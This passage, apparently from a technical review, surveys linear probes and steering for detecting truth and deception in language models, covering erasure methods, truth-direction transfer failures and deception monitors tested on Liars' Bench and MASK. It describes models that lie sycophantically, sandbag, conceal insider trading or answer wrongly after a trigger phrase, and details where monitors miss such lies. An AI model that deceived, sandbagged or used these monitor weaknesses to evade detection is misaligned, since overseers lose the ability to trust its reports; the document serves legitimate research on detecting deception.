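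The result can also depend on the layer and token position tested. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal signals at different tokens, so a test at only one position could have missed the distinction. But when many layers or positions are tested, the best result is likely to look good by chance. Said and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing their layers on ten topics and measuring agreement on fifteen others.

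### Erasing one kind and retraining

Researchers can also erase all linear information about one kind of harm, such as violence, from the activations and then train a new probe to detect another, such as fraud. If the new probe still works, the activations contain information about fraud beyond what the two kinds share. If its accuracy falls to chance, the erased information included everything a linear probe could use to detect fraud at that layer.

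Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a probe, removes the probe's direction *w* (scaled to length 1) from every activation, and repeats until no new probe beats guessing:

*x* ← *x* − (*w* · *x*)*w*

On a set of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender from 100% to 49%. The vectors did not necessarily have 35 representations of gender, since *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved comparable results with one projection along a difference in means, and disturbed the remaining information less. The earlier noise example shows how a single difference can take more than one round to remove. Removing the detector (1, 0.01) leaves the two groups' averages about 1 apart on the second number, where the next probe can detect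 the gap. Removing the difference in means (1, 1) makes the averages equal in one step.

*LEACE* (2023) proved that equal averages are exactly what is needed. When they are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected error than a constant guess, for any of the standard convex measures of error. The method of the same name makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

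*r*(*x*) = *x* − *d* × [*w* · (*x* − *m*)] / (*w* · *d*), where *w* = Σ⁻¹*d*

Here *m* is the average of all activations and *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages. LEACE uses the noise-adjusted detector *w* to measure how strongly an activation has the property, then subtracts the corresponding amount of *d*. Ordinary ablation uses *d* for both steps. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the two methods are equivalent when the activations have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance.

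An erasure test provides evidence only when the probe is tested on new examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scores exactly 0.5 by construction. Nonlinear information can also survive erasure. After the 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy.

The most serious problem for safety research arises when two labels tend to occur together, as harmful requests and refusals do. Erasing refusal then also removes part of the harm signal because most refused requests in the data are harmful, so a drop in the harm probe's accuracy could occur without a shared representation. He et al. proved that when two yes-or-no labels are associated, no method can remove all linear information about one, both overall and among examples with the same value of the other, and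 still keep linear information about the other. They demonstrated this on chest X-rays, where the presence of a chest tube was strongly associated with the diagnosis. After LEACE erased the tube label, probes could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. For harm and refusal, researchers can address the problem by including enough refused harmless requests and answered harmful ones, and by testing each group separately.

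Erasure can also reveal general and specific directions in the same model. Ying and colleagues first removed directions trained on all kinds of truth together, then trained probes on one kind at a time. If one of these probes works on its own kind but fails on the others, the model has information specific to that kind in addition to whatever the first step removed.

### Double dissociation by steering

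Probes alone cannot show whether two behaviours have separate controls, so researchers also need to intervene. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested two kinds of sycophancy for double dissociation, a standard from cognitive science. Psychologists treat two mental processes as distinct when damage can impair either one and leave the other intact. In a language model, steering along each behaviour's direction should change only that behaviour.

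Invented figures for two kinds of lie show what a clear result would look like:

| Intervention | Rate of lies about facts | Rate of lies about plans |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40% | 40% |
| Subtract the facts direction | 10% | 39% |
| Subtract the plans direction | 41% | 12% |
| Subtract a random direction | 39% | 40% |

Both directions had to be tested, because lies about plans might have stayed at 39% under the facts direction only because they are harder to change. Steering the plans direction reduced these lies to 12%, which rules out that explanation. The two results show that the model's controls for these behaviours are at least partly separate at the layer tested. The behaviours could still share a representation earlier in the model. If one signal for dishonesty fed two later pathways, steering those pathways would still produce a double dissociation.

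If each direction changes both behaviours, a shared control is the simplest explanation, but there are others. Two directions computed from the same baseline may overlap for that reason alone. Strong steering may also disrupt the model's behaviour in general. Reading the output can help check for this, as can a comparison with a random direction that has an equal side effect on unrelated text. In one steering test, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the model appeared to follow the developer's instruction in 28% of its replies, but 98% of all replies were repetition loops.

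## Probe transfer tests on truth

Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on number comparisons labelled Spanish translations correctly, which suggested that large models have one truth direction for many subjects. But researchers who tested other sentences and tasks found probes that failed or gave reversed answers.

### Probes that reversed on negated sentences

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reported the failure on negated sentences described earlier. In LLaMA-30b, an early Meta model, probes trained only on affirmative statements were 37–41% accurate on negated scientific facts. Adding the affirmative versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60%.

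A probe that had found nothing would score about 50%, so a lower score suggests that it found a signal that negation reverses. Four sentences show what that signal could be:

| Sentence | Is it true? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

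For the two affirmative sentences, the answers in both columns are the same. A probe trained only on such sentences may therefore learn to detect the match instead of truth. If it does, it will label true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found both signals in several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One direction separates true from false statements in general. The other separates them in opposite ways depending on polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated, so it corresponds to the last column of the table. If *t*_G is the general direction and *t*_P the polarity-dependent one, the difference between true and false statements is

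affirmative: *t*_A = *t*_G + *t*_P

negated: *t*_N = *t*_G − *t*_P

When a difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative sentences scores negated ones, the average gap between true and false is

*t*_A · *t*_N = |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²

The probe transfers if the general part is longer and reverses if the polarity part is longer. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured a reversal in a small Qwen model. The cosine between the affirmative direction *t*_A and the negated direction *t*_N was −0.415. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, and the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts.

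Any two directions can be split into a sum and a difference like this, so the evidence for a general truth direction has to come from transfer. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on *t*_G detected simple lies with 95% accuracy and more complex, realistic ones with 82%. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether *t*_G might combine narrower features, some of which could change sign on, say, French text. One author replied that they could not rule this out, although *t*_G had worked on unseen topics, sentence types and realistic scenarios.

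Finding a truth direction without labeling sentences as true or false does not avoid the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues (2022), which trains a probe to give each sentence and its negation opposite scores. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It met the training requirement by detecting negation, and its accuracy was 55%. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that could coincide with truth in a typical data set, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and easy to check online.

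### Separate directions for separate tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argued that the problem goes well beyond negation. They asked models questions from seven data sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and trained a probe on each set to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. Probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other, but most other pairs were below 0.5 and transferred poorly. When the researchers let each probe use only a few of the 3,584 numbers in an activation, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different numbers.

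*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower cosines between directions for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions. Most were below 0.17 in five models, and none exceeded 0.31. Low plain cosines are weak evidence on their own of a real difference between tasks, because Ying and colleagues found near-zero cosines between truth probes that transferred to each other almost perfectly. The transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues found are better evidence.

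Unlike Marks and Tegmark's probes, theirs also had to predict the model's errors. A probe can do this by recognising hard questions, which models are more likely to get wrong. Such a probe might not transfer from trivia to calculations, because hard questions may look quite different in the two. But difficulty cannot explain every failure to transfer. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a right and a wrong answer to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both answers belonged to the same question, so its difficulty could not help a probe distinguish them. Probes on this set had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models, but probes trained on one question set scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several sets together raised the scores to 0.73–0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

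Pooling tasks helped less in experiments by Azizian and colleagues. They trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever task they held out. A more flexible detector, which could choose among 16 small networks for each input, did no better. The best weighted sum of the other six probes they could find also performed worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. A monitor using such probes would be hard to calibrate on new tasks. To keep false alarms (wrong answers accepted as correct) safely below their 30% limit, the researchers had to set a threshold so strict that the probes recognised only 24% of correct answers.

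### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues set out to explain why some truth probes transfer so well and others so badly. They wrote or adapted statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid or invalid inference
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring in Tolkien's story
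- ethical, in which the model calls an action wrong or not wrong

Some of the false versions changed a number or substituted a wrong name instead of adding "not", which made it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting negation.

They added two kinds of lying. For the sycophantic lies, they first asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again as a user who claimed to be an expert and named a preferred answer. If the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with the user, they counted the reply as a lie. In the honest comparison, the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not succeed by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B, their main model, lied in this way on 8.5% of questions.

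Ying and colleagues call the second kind expectation-inverted. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement then does what the user asked, so they labelled false statements honest and true ones lies. Few philosophers would call these true statements lies, because the speaker does not believe them to be false. The set is still useful because it separates a statement's truth from whether it meets the user's expectations.

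In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes for each of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four but scored about 0.55, close to chance, on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, which suggests that it had partly learned plain truth with the labels reversed. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets, it did about as well on each set as the best probe for that set.

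This result supports the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, according to which a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality. The weighted cosine described earlier predicted these transfer results much better than plain cosine did, because the activations effectively varied along fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions, but it does not explain how the model produces the signals that the probes detect.

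Ying and colleagues used iterative erasure to isolate directions of different generality, starting with probes trained on all the data. The first direction classified every kind of truth correctly at least 85% of the time, and the next four also did well on every kind. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of kinds, and finally trained probes on single kinds. Most of these single-kind probes worked on their own kind but were close to chance on the others. The model therefore has information specific to particular kinds of truth, which the earlier successful transfer between the five kinds had hidden. As in the earlier erasure of gender, the number of rounds does not show how many general signals the model has.

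Erasing one kind of truth at a time also revealed partly shared directions. For example, after Ying and colleagues erased logical truth, a probe trained on another kind could still classify statements of that kind perfectly but fail on some of the kinds to which it had previously transferred. They fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, and it assigned most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six kinds. However, the fit penalised total capacity, and one shared dimension adds less to that total than several separate ones, so the fit was biased towards sharing. The uneven failures after erasure are more direct evidence that different groups of kinds share different directions.

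### The effect of post-training

Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The probe directions for ordinary truth and sycophantic lying were also less alike after post-training.

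Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The model might come to represent agreeing with users separately from stating falsehoods. Comparing chat and base models cannot establish this, because post-training changes many things at once and could separate the two signals without affecting how often the model gives in to users. The effect is also less robust outside the Llama family. In two Qwen models, it appeared only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly, penalising large weights more heavily during training.

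The drop matters for monitoring even if its cause is unknown, because a truth probe developed on a base model may lose accuracy on the chat model that people use. Since 0.74 is already mediocre, a developer who wants to catch sycophantic lies would need examples of them in the probe's training data in either case.

### Layers, difficulty and instructions

Most of these studies read one layer, or a few. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their statements required different amounts of work to check:

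| Task | Example | Where probes can detect truth in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| Counting | Exactly two of these five cities are in Germany | Late layers, less well |
| Arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers, worse as operations are added |

The pattern makes sense if a model can look up where Paris is in its early layers but needs more layers to calculate a sum or keep a count. The difficulty begins with lists of three cities, because with two the model can check "exactly two" by confirming both facts, without counting. A monitor that reads an early layer could therefore detect false facts but miss false calculations.

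Layer choice also affected transfer to negated statements. In the 32-layer Llama model, a probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on new ones by layer 4. At layers 4 to 10, however, its AUROC on the negated statements was about 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

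Poulis and colleagues explain this by measuring how much of the variation related to truth lies along Bürger and colleagues' two directions:

| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |
| 16 and later | falling | larger |

Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where the two are equal. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional arrangement is a temporary stage in the model's processing. Plausibly, the model first looks up whether the city and country match and then applies the word "not", which would produce the two directions in that order.

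Two other results fit this pattern less well. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored below chance on negated facts at the last layer of LLaMA-30b, which is larger than any model Poulis and colleagues tested, and also four and eight layers earlier. Their probes were small neural networks instead of linear probes, and they read the token before the full stop, whereas Poulis and colleagues read the full stop. The model may not yet have combined information from the whole sentence at that earlier token. Vicidomini's reversal occurred about halfway through the Qwen model, at a layer chosen for its accuracy on affirmative sentences. The general direction may become dominant at a later layer in some models than in others, or only at some tokens.

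Even at a late layer, easy and harder tasks could require different truth probes. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting sets of five cities scored 0.82 on new examples, while one trained on pairs of cities scored only 0.57 on the same examples. The activations contained information about whether the harder statements were true, but the direction learned from the easier ones did not capture it. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.

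They then put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Probes trained with and without this instruction had very different directions, especially for recall, and a probe trained without the instruction could lose much of its accuracy when tested with it. Probes trained under differently worded requests to judge a statement had similar directions. The instruction also improved some transfers between tasks. In Llama, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to factual recall without an instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. In Gemma, transfer from counting to recall improved most clearly.

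Neither random words nor "Read the following sentence" produced the same gain in transfer. Leaving out the word "Answer" made the directions resemble those without any instruction, so the question alone was not enough. At "Answer:", the model may be preparing to write "yes" or "no", and the probe may be detecting that coming reply. Every task would then share that signal, even if the model computed the answer differently for each one. Comparing the probes with the models' replies would help test this explanation, but Poulis and colleagues did not do so. A monitor of ordinary conversations could not rely on the signal, because users rarely ask a model to judge each statement it makes.

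### Whether a pooled probe finds one signal or adds several

Ying and colleagues argue that the success of their pooled probe reconciles the earlier findings, because a general truth direction exists but probes trained on one kind of data fail to find it. Azizian and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar result. Their probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They took this as evidence that the separate directions were nearly orthogonal, since overlapping directions would interfere when added. But overlapping directions that point the same way reinforce one another, and adding two identical probes gives the same probe at twice the length. The match between the pooled probe and the sum is therefore consistent with either account.

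The pooled probe's accuracy could in principle help to decide, because adding unrelated signals also adds their noise. Suppose there are seven orthogonal signals of equal strength, with equal noise in every direction. If each separate probe's scores for true and false statements lie 4 standard deviations apart, its AUROC is 0.998. For the sum of the seven, the gap shrinks to

4 / √7 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations

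and the AUROC falls to 0.86. If the original gap were 10 standard deviations, however, the sum would still reach 0.996. Azizian and colleagues' pooled probe did slightly worse than the separate ones, as a sum would, while Ying and colleagues' pooled probe lost almost nothing. Without knowing how wide the original gaps were, neither result rules out a sum.

Testing a pooled probe on a kind missing from its training data is more revealing. Azizian and colleagues' probes failed this test, and probes trained on ordinary truth failed on sycophantic lies. However, Liu and colleagues (2024), cited by Ying and colleagues, trained probes on more than 40 varied data sets and found that they transferred robustly to new tasks. With that many data sets, some probably resemble the new task, so the transfer could come from either many partly shared signals or a single general one.

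A probe must give true statements low scores to classify the expectation-inverted set correctly, but high scores to classify ordinary facts correctly. A direction that measures only whether a statement is true cannot do both, so the pooled probe must rely at least partly on something else. It may detect whether a statement fits what the situation calls for, or it may combine signals that are active in different situations. Neither is what people usually mean by truth, even though the probe's scores agree with the honesty labels.

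Vicidomini's results show that the choice of method can make a single truth direction look less effective than it could be. On a mixture of two factual data sets, the direction along which pairs of true and false statements differed most had an AUROC of 0.638, while a trained linear probe reached 0.841. A linear probe also scores statements along a single direction, so one direction could handle the mixture fairly well, though it was not the dominant one. Vicidomini takes the gap as a sign that the truth direction varies with the material, but another of Vicidomini's findings is stronger evidence for this. Across 14 models, the directions for different categories of fact had a similar arrangement, which sampling noise alone would be unlikely to produce.

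Detecting these directions does not show which of them the model uses. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an investor whose uncle always gives wrong stock tips. The investor can make accurate forecasts by reversing the tips, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate information that the model does not use.

Ying and colleagues therefore steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions, along 14 specific directions and one general one. They measured the ratio of the model's probability for the right answer to its probability for a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 and the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which means the odds of the right answer over the wrong one rose by about 5% or fell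 by about 7%. The effects were larger where the model was already confident and close to zero where it initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability, so steering mostly adjusted confidence and did not correct mistakes.

They offer two explanations for the general direction's harmful effect. The first is that it may mix factual truth with sycophancy, which makes it poorly suited to a test of factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which supports this explanation. The second is that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and only those specific parts influence the output. In that case, it could be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. The second explanation must also explain why adding the useful parts together would do harm. The obvious reason would be interference from the sycophancy part, so the two explanations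 may be largely the same.

Cho and colleagues found a larger effect with a direction derived from TruthfulQA. Steering along it changed Qwen2-7B's rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points, and a search for the part of the activation that affected the model's judgement found at most five relevant dimensions. This direction, too, came from only one kind of material. A harder test of a general truth direction would be to derive it from facts, arithmetic and sycophantic replies together, then see whether steering along it made the model more accurate on a fourth kind of material not used to derive it.

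## Probe transfer tests on lying and deception

Probes trained to tell ordinary true statements from false ones scored close to chance on sycophantic lies that a Llama model told without being instructed to lie, so a monitor for deception needs different training data. The standard choice is pairs in which a model produces the same statement under an honest instruction and under a dishonest one. Probes trained this way detect some kinds of lie almost perfectly but give others lower deception scores than honest replies. Either the model represents different kinds of deception differently, or the probes have learned something that merely accompanies deception in their training data.

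### The instruction-pair probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced this probe, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes how it works. A researcher presents a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's reply under two different system prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researcher trains the probe to identify from the model's activations which prompt it received. The last five tokens are discarded, so the text stops at "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false. A new reply's score is the average of the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

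The two copies contain the same words, so the probe cannot distinguish them by the statement's text alone. It has to detect some lasting effect of the instruction, which Natarajan and colleagues interpret as an intention to deceive. Both instructions also ask the model to pretend, which should make the probe less likely to classify all role-play as deception.

The probe transferred well from one-line facts to longer scenarios. Its AUROC was above 0.96 on replies that concealed insider trading and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The result may not hold for every model. Natarajan and colleagues used the same instructions with Google's Gemma 2 9B and measured an AUROC of only 0.518 on sandbagging.

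The probe also fired on honest replies, especially fiction and role-play. Levy (2024) had earlier found a similar fault in related probes, which seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on sets of only honest replies and found false alarms there too. They suspect the probes respond to cues such as high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters and negative sentiment. They add that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes may detect topics related to deception.

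The share of lies a monitor catches also depends on its alarm threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code computed this threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the monitor judges a reply by the average of its token scores. Correcting the threshold lowered the share caught in a role-playing data set from 96% to 73.2%.

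### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on many kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven data sets. The replies are on-policy and come from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counts as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and the benchmark treats what a model consistently asserts without pressure to lie as its belief. This definition excludes honest mistakes, but also Mary's true but misleading answer about her ex-boyfriend.

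One of the benchmark's own detectors is an instruction-pair probe, which reads layer 20 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. Its results varied widely:

| Data set | What the model lies about | AUROC in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | A property of its own, such as being human, after an instruction to convince the user | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | Facts about the world, after encouragement to lie | 0.95 |
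| Insider trading | Its own conduct in a trading scenario | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender, after training to hide this | 0.45 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.41 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to such a question | 0.12 |
| Soft trigger | Questions that it has learned to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase | – |

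The probe did well on the three data sets in which the prompt encourages the model to lie, and poorly where the motive to lie came from training or from the hazardous subject. We would expect this pattern if the probe mainly detects the effect of being told to deceive. Similarly, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that separated instructed deception from honest replies almost perfectly but barely detected uninstructed deception.

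A probe trained on the benchmark itself reached 0.97 on the knowledge reports, so the activations do contain the information that the instruction-pair probe missed. That probe's score of 0.12 means it ranked most honest replies as more deceptive than most lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same reversal in a Mistral model, where five types of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19. They concluded that the model's representation of a plain fabrication is inverted when the model falsely denies having hazardous knowledge.

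A simpler explanation is the wording of the replies. In the Llama data, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that labels every denial a lie has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations, and the opposite rule has 0.084. If a probe happened to give denials low scores, its results would therefore seem to show an inverted representation of lying. Random directions can also produce extreme results on these data. At Llama's middle layer, Al Zami and colleagues found that about one random direction in 40 had an AUROC above 0.926, so, by symmetry, about one in 40 should have an AUROC below 0.074.

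The reversal also depends on the layer. When Al Zami and colleagues trained an instruction-pair probe at the middle layer, its AUROC on the knowledge reports was 0.936 instead of 0.12. Yet it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. The lies scored higher than honest replies in the same data set, but a single threshold set this way for all subjects would have missed them. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests on Mistral, the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe on multiple-choice lies changed in the other direction, falling from 0.64 at an early layer to 0.31 at a later one.

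### Matching probes to types of deception

If deception takes several forms inside a model, a probe for each form should do better than one general probe. Natarajan and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 9B. They took 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, from a published classification and wrote a pair of instructions for each. For concealment, the honest instruction is to be transparent about the basis for claims, and the dishonest one is to hide how the model knows things or omit relevant context. They also wrote pairs that varied the phrasing without targeting any type.

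They first trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, the facts in the training statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. When they repeated the test in Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

The result shows that the instruction matters much more than the subject of the training statements, but not which part of the instruction matters. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect kinds of deceptive intent, because changing the instruction changes the intent, while changing the facts changes only the content. But a new instruction also changes the vocabulary, the length and the role the model is to play.

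They then tested the probes on ten data sets, including several from Liars' Bench and from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie:

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten data sets |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each data set | 0.797 |

The first two rows suggest that better instructions improve a general probe only slightly. The third row depends on choosing probes after seeing the test results. Picking the highest of many scores produces a gain even when no probe suits a data set better than another. If 16 equally good probes had scores that varied around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would average about 0.79.

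Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly split each data set in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. That probe also ranked first on the second half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% if the ranking were random. Some probes therefore suit particular data sets better than others do. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples from the data set, which could instead be used to train a probe directly. Probes trained directly reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

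A monitor's developer would need to choose a probe from a description of the threat alone. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by generating a new data set for each of the 16 types, prompting the model to deceive in that way or to avoid doing so. The probe for the matching type beat the generic probe in 12 of the 16 cases. It ranked in the top three of the 16 probes in eight cases, compared with about three expected by chance. This is evidence for some specialisation, but instructions produced both the training examples and the deceptive test replies, so the matching probe could have recognised the effect of a similar instruction. Natarajan and colleagues also note that many different probes scored highly on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that these probes share a signal.

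The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies also had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another across the test replies, so these six human categories did not produce six independent detectors. The probe for counterfeit evidence was the only one that did not group with any others.

In one example, a prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The generic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it resembles the pooled probe in Ying and colleagues' study, which had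 to give true statements different scores depending on what the user had asked for. On the MASK data set of lies about well-known facts, where roles that call for lying are common, the generic probe scored 0.374 and the best type-specific probe scored 0.697.

More varied training data did not reliably improve a general probe. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on Natarajan and colleagues' instruction pairs and tested them on lies they had prompted 31 open models to tell. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed) was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for probes trained on the original pair. Changes for individual models ranged from a gain of 0.08 to a loss of 0.13.

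Moustafa and colleagues added fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture to the training data for their probes, and compared these probes with one trained without the additions. The best type of lie to add depended on the layer and the test. At an early layer, exaggerations gave the best probe for the convincing game and omissions the best for the knowledge reports, while at a later layer fabrications did best on the convincing game. The mixture never came first, whereas Ying and colleagues' pooled truth probe had matched the best specialised ones. However, the mixture probably contained fewer examples of each type, since Moustafa and colleagues used about 1,000 additional examples in total. They also ran no significance tests. In a separate comparison, they found that features from a sparse autoencoder worked about as well as ordinary activations for detecting deception.

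### False and honest denials in the same words

Al Zami and colleagues compared two directions that can be found without labelled lies. The first, a persona direction, is the difference in means between deceptive roles that the model plays, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They started with a published set of eight deceptive and seven honest roles. To these they added four deceptive characters who know an answer but deny it, and six honest counterparts, some who don't know the answer and some who are willing to say what they know.

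At Llama's middle layer, this extended persona direction had a mean AUROC of 0.899 over five Liars' Bench data sets, compared with 0.778 for an instruction-pair probe at the same layer. Much of its apparent advantage over other detectors came from the knowledge reports, where the wording of a denial could explain the high score. A direction built from the ten new roles alone flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know.

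To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The two groups still answered different questions, so even a random direction might separate them by subject. To account for this, they scored 1,000 random directions and checked whether a candidate direction beat at least 97.5% of them.

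They built the second direction to measure knowledge. It compares 60 questions that the model can answer with 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. After every question they put the same denial into the model's reply, then took the difference in means. The results on matched wording differed between models:

| Model | Best of three persona directions | Knowledge direction | Score that 97.5% of random directions fall below |
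|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The persona directions did no better than good random directions in Llama and Qwen, and only one of the three did clearly better in Mistral. Their earlier success on lies about knowledge came mostly from the wording. The knowledge direction did better in Llama and Mistral, narrowly passed in Qwen and failed in Gemma. The Gemma test is the least informative because it included only 34 lies and matched only the opening sentence of the replies.

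Even the better results do not prove that the direction measures knowledge. A classifier that saw only the text of the 120 questions could tell answerable from unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may reflect the kind of question. The honest denials in the test also concerned questions that have answers, but ones the model did not know. An instruction-pair probe at the same layer did about as well in Llama, scoring 0.779. On a fine-tuned model that hides the user's gender, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 in Llama but 0.440 in Mistral.

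A direction for knowledge would not be a direction for lying in any case. Whether a reply about the model's own knowledge is a lie depends on both what it knows and what it claims:

| | Claims to know | Denies knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Honest | False denial |
| Does not know it | Bluff | Honest |

A false denial involves both knowledge and denial, an honest reply involves one of them, and a bluff involves neither. If each adds 1 to a score, the false denial gets 2, the honest replies 1 and the bluff 0. Reversing both signs puts the bluff first and the false denial last. No weights on these two signals would place both kinds of lie above both kinds of honest reply. A linear probe could detect both lies only if the activations also contained a separate signal for the mismatch between knowledge and claim. Nearly all the lies in this data set are false denials, so good probe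 performance on it cannot show whether the model has such a signal.

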